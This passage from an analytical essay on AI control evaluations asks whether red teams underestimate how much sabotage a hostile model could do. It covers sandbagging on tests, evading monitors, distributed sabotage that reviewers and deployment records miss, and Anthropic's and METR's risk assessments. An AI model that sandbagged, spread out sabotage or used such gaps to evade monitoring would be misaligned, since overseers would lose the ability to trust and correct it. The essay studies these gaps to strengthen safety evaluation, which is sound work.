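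| Chance that the red team finds a real flaw | Belief in safety after a pass, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 59% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

Mayo doesn't measure evidence by probabilities of this kind, and would ask where the starting figures came from. But either approach requires the company to know how good its red team is at finding flaws.

The company usually doesn't know how likely its red team is to break flawed safeguards. Suppose it thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely. A pass then raises its confidence in the safeguards from 50% to 71%. A pass should also lower its probability that the red team is the strong one from 50% to 39%, because weak red teams report more passes.

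More tests help if they would fail for different reasons. Seven independent red teams that each find a real flaw 30% of the time would all miss it about 8% of the time. That is slightly better than one team that finds it 90% of the time and so misses it 10% of the time. A single team that repeats the same work seven times would add very little after the first attempt.

Some safeguards hold regardless of who attacks, so results for them aren't limited to the attacker used in the test. If the company let its agent change live systems in only 40 tasks a month, and one task could do at most one unit of harm, no attack policy could do 50 units of harm in a month. The overall plutonium balance is similar, because its chance of detecting a loss depends on the amount missing and not on the pattern of theft.

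The company still has to check that the limit works and that one task can't do more than one unit of harm. A red team of ordinary skill might settle both questions, since they are narrower than finding the best attack. But automated monitors and human reviewers react to what an action looks like, so their test results depend on who chose the actions.

### How far the attacker fell short

Evaluators have admitted that their attackers were weak in tests that bear directly on sabotage. Anthropic did so for its strategy test of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model had to take harmful one-time actions at the optimal frequency. Mowshowitz suggests assuming that future models have this ability, because a hostile model has a reason to fail such a test. Redwood Research similarly says that the experimental evidence that the later Claude Mythos Preview couldn't evade monitoring was fairly weak, and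 that the model may have noticed the tests and underperformed. Outside testers sometimes find stronger capabilities than the developers do, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Kumari reports two reasons Anthropic gives for why a model might sandbag. It might want to be deployed or to face less monitoring, or it might be reluctant to behave dishonestly. Even a well-meaning model that dislikes deceiving people could therefore attack weakly and lead its developer to overestimate the safeguards.

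A test attacker can also be stronger than the model, because people may have written it a plan that the model would never have devised. Heavy elicitation sometimes adds almost nothing, as OpenAI found when it trained gpt-oss on security challenges. Evaluators therefore have to estimate, for each test, how far the attacker falls short of the model, which they can do in several ways.

One approach is to plot the best attack found so far against the effort spent finding it. In a hypothetical example, two red teams report the same final figure.

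| Hours of work | Best harm found by Team X | Best harm found by Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 9 |
| 20 | 22 | 14 |
| 40 | 26 | 19 |
| 80 | 28 | 24 |
| 160 | 29 | 29 |

Team X's gain halves with each doubling of its hours, so on this trend it would never get past 30 units. Team Y gains 5 units with every doubling. If that continued, it would reach 54 units after 5,120 hours, which is more than two years of work for one person but about a week for 31 copies of a model working around the clock. A company that saw only each team's final score of 29 would treat the two results as equal.

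A flat curve can mislead. No model could complete AISI's 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a plot of completions that stopped at 20 million would have been flat at zero. The curve can also rise through luck alone, because the team keeps its highest scores. Evaluators avoid this winner's curse by measuring each new best attack on fresh tasks.

Evaluators can also have the model draft many plans, run them, and measure how the harm done by the best plan grows with the number of drafts. Suppose the best of 100 plans does 20 units of harm and the best of 1,000 does 26. If every tenfold increase adds another 6 units, the best of a million would do 44. Jones and colleagues used a similar pattern to forecast rare bad outputs from small samples.

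Their method would be harder to use here. Running 1,000 month-long plans means running a million tasks. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, which is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to tell whether an attack does 30 units of harm or 50. A sandbagging model would also leave its best plans out of the drafts.

The third method estimates how many attack strategies exist by comparing the lists of two red teams that work independently. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 12 attack strategies, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's strategies, so it presumably found about half of all strategies, and the estimated total is 12 × 10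 / 6 = 20. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that neither found. With numbers this small, the margin of error for the total runs from 16 to about 25.

This calculation assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that five of the six shared strategies are so obvious that any red team would list them. The teams then found 7 and 5 of the less obvious strategies, with only 1 in common. This suggests that there are 35 less obvious strategies and 40 in all, so 24 are missing from the lists. Real findings can be this uneven, as they were for the professionals on the university network.

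Two teams that use the same model may also miss the same strategies, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimate too low. The method counts strategies but doesn't measure their harm, so four missing strategies could all be weak, or one of them could do 60 units of harm.

All three methods tend to underestimate the shortfall. The effort curve leaves out approaches nobody tried, the drafts leave out plans the model withheld, and the overlap leaves out attacks that all the teams missed. A steep curve or a small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but stopping because of a flat curve or a large overlap is harder to justify.

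### Whether spreading the harm widens the gap

A small weakness in each action can become a large one over many actions. Suppose the safeguards catch 2% of the red team's harmful actions but would catch only 1% of the model's best ones. For a single action, the red team escapes 98% of the time and the model at its best 99%, a shortfall of one point. Now suppose the attack takes 50 actions, the checks are independent, and the company removes the agent after the first detection. The red team gets through all 50 about 36% of the time and the model at its best just over 60%, a shortfall of 24 points.

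Distributed sabotage is also harder to elicit, because the reward for a month's work comes late and few people could demonstrate all of it. Testing the wrong attack pattern can badly mislead evaluators. In the two-period plutonium example, the test that caught 99.9% of losses taken in a single period caught 88% when the thief split the loss evenly across both.

Concentrated attacks may produce fewer shortfalls than distributed ones, but the shortfalls can be larger. If a company's agent could do 50 units of harm in one action, and the red team never thinks of that action, the team may measure zero harm, a shortfall of 50 units. Missing one idea in a distributed attack usually causes a smaller shortfall, because a mediocre version still does some harm, and the red team can see the total rise as it improves the attack.

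Another objection is that the models may be bad at sustained sabotage. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, and less reassurance against other harms. If a model can't sustain a plan across 1,000 tasks, even its best distributed attack is weak, so a red team that finds only a weak attack has missed little.

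Some distributed sabotage requires neither memory nor a plan. A model could do slightly worse work on every task, and Anthropic itself classed diffuse sabotage as low in complexity. Behavior that simple should also be fairly easy to elicit. The claim is most plausible for attacks where the model can coordinate its actions over a month but the red team hasn't found a way to make it do so. More attacks will fit this description as models get better at long tasks.

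No experiment described here compares the two shortfalls directly. Researchers could make the comparison with password-locked models, by hiding the ability to carry out one grave action in some models and the ability to coordinate many small ones in others. They would then put the same effort into recovering each ability. If they recovered 90% of the first and 50% of the second, that would support the claim. For now, the claim is the least secure of the five premises because it rests on arithmetic and on the difficulty of training for long tasks.

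### What the red team gets in return

Red teams have advantages that a real agent may lack. They know the safeguards, they can try again after a failure, and they are told to attack. These advantages might be large enough to offset a poor plan.

Evaluators can measure how much the red team's advantages matter by removing them. Suppose the red team does 30 units of harm with full knowledge of the safeguards and unlimited tries, and 16 units without either, so the advantages add 14 units. Suppose also that the real agent has neither advantage but has a better plan. If that plan would do 10 units more harm than the red team's 16, the agent would do 26 units, and the test with the advantages overstated the danger. If it would do 25 units more, the agent would do 41, and the test understated the danger.

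**Knowledge of the defence** doesn't make up for a red team's weakness if the real agent has the same knowledge. An agent that works on its developer's code may have read the code for the safeguards. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may know more about how the company oversees them than its researchers believe.

Giving a red team repeated tries can greatly exaggerate the danger. A red team whose attack works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, while an agent that gets only one try has a 20% chance. The red team has this advantage in concentrated attacks, where a failure usually exposes the attacker. In distributed sabotage, a reviewer may take a failed attempt for an honest mistake, and the deployed agent can then try again too. Repeated tries therefore do the least to make up for a weak red team in distributed sabotage, which may be the hardest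 kind of attack to elicit.

Ordering a model to attack makes a test harsher than reality if the model is well-meaning, but it doesn't make the model any more skilled. A company that thinks there is a one in 20 chance that its model is hostile might divide the expected harm by 20. It would then be relying on its opinion of the model's motives, which a control evaluation is supposed to avoid.

European banks compensate more deliberately for the limits of their test attackers. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework under which hired attackers test a financial firm's live systems, guided by intelligence about groups that might target it. Since January 2025, EU law has required the more important firms to run such tests at least every three years. The hired attackers have a few months, while a real group might take years. If the hired attackers get stuck, the few people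 at the firm who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to a system they failed to enter. The test can then cover the defences further in, and the test report records the help.

A control evaluation could report its results in the same way. For example, a red team might do 12 units of harm unaided, 35 after one leg-up and 55 after two. The company would learn that its agent is two steps away from serious damage, and which steps they are. Reporting only the 12 would hide this, and reporting only the 55 would overstate what the model can do. But people can give a leg-up only over obstacles they know about, so they can't supply a strategy that nobody at the company has thought of.

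A company can allow for attacks its red team missed, without knowing what they are, by adding a safety margin: it sets its limit for measured harm well below the level at which damage becomes serious. Aircraft designers do this when they build a structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. They have decades of load measurements, but control evaluators have no comparable record from which to choose a factor.

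Comparisons from related fields give some idea of how large the gap can be. In the work on language models, fitting attacks to the defence raised the average of the highest success rates by a factor of 1.9. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 2.7 times as much with the best software as with the worst. For one image defence, a fitted attack raised the error rate by a factor of 3.5. A safety factor of two would have covered only the smallest of these gaps. The examples come from different kinds of test and include some striking failures, so they don't give a typical factor for control evaluations. A safety factor also fails when the red team measures zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

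Giving the red team generous advantages and also applying a large safety margin can make a test far too pessimistic. Suppose serious damage starts at 50 units of harm and the company applies a safety factor of 3.5, so it passes an agent only when the red team does less than about 14 units. If three advantages each raise the measured harm by half, the red team does about 3.4 times as much harm as an agent with none of them. At the 14-unit limit, an agent without those advantages would do only about 4 units of harm. The company would turn away useful agents or pay for reviewers it doesn't need.

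It would be better to give the red team only the advantages the real agent might have, and add a single margin for the red team's estimated shortfall. The size of the margin would still be a guess, but anyone could see and dispute it.

Advantages given to the red team can make up for a lack of time, and repeated tries can make up for clumsy execution, so the claim that nothing makes up for the shortfall is too strong. But neither reliably makes up for the lack of a better plan that the red team never imagined or the model withheld. A developer who says the test was harsh enough overall has to show that the red team's advantages outweighed the shortfall.

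### What Anthropic's decisions rest on

A misleading result does harm only if someone relies on it. Anthropic's public risk reports describe in detail how a developer combines sabotage tests with other evidence. While its risk rating was still "very low", Anthropic wrote that the risk was higher than for previous models and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. The August 2026 report, which raised the rating to "low", covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

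Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if its models can't misbehave covertly, but much weaker evidence if they can.

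Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against the kind of attacker that a control evaluation assumes. It considers them "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is the closest match to a consistently hostile model. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely.

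METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reached a similar view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

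A weak red team makes the safeguards look strong and the model look harmless, because evaluators also judge a model's capabilities by what it manages to do in tests. If the low rating never depended much on the safeguards, overestimating them can't have done much harm. But a company that relies instead on the model's apparent lack of capability may be making the same mistake. Redwood Research suggests that the lack of covert capabilities for sophisticated sabotage may be the most important single argument in such reports. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

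Some of the evidence for limited capabilities doesn't come from red teams, so a poor attack policy can't distort it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on experience with earlier models. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it found several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

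A clean deployment record is much better evidence about concentrated attacks than about distributed sabotage. A grave action would probably cause damage that somebody noticed. Weeks of slightly worse research would produce no incident to report, so we would expect about the same clean record whether or not the sabotage was happening. By Mayo's standard, deployment barely tests the claim that the model does no distributed sabotage.

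Staff opinion has also replaced test results. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. The models had already reached the top of the scale on most tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic judged their capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

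METR has thus repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. This may mean that experts already allow for weak tests and nobody is falsely reassured, but outsiders can't check how large an allowance the experts made. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. The piece also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

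Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. METR had far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the study, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*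 (2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

Any reassurance from models' limited capabilities may also be short-lived. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

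The October review of misalignment risk appeared 97 days after the last date the risk report covered. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the security tasks that models could complete would have become about 1.6 times as long in that time.
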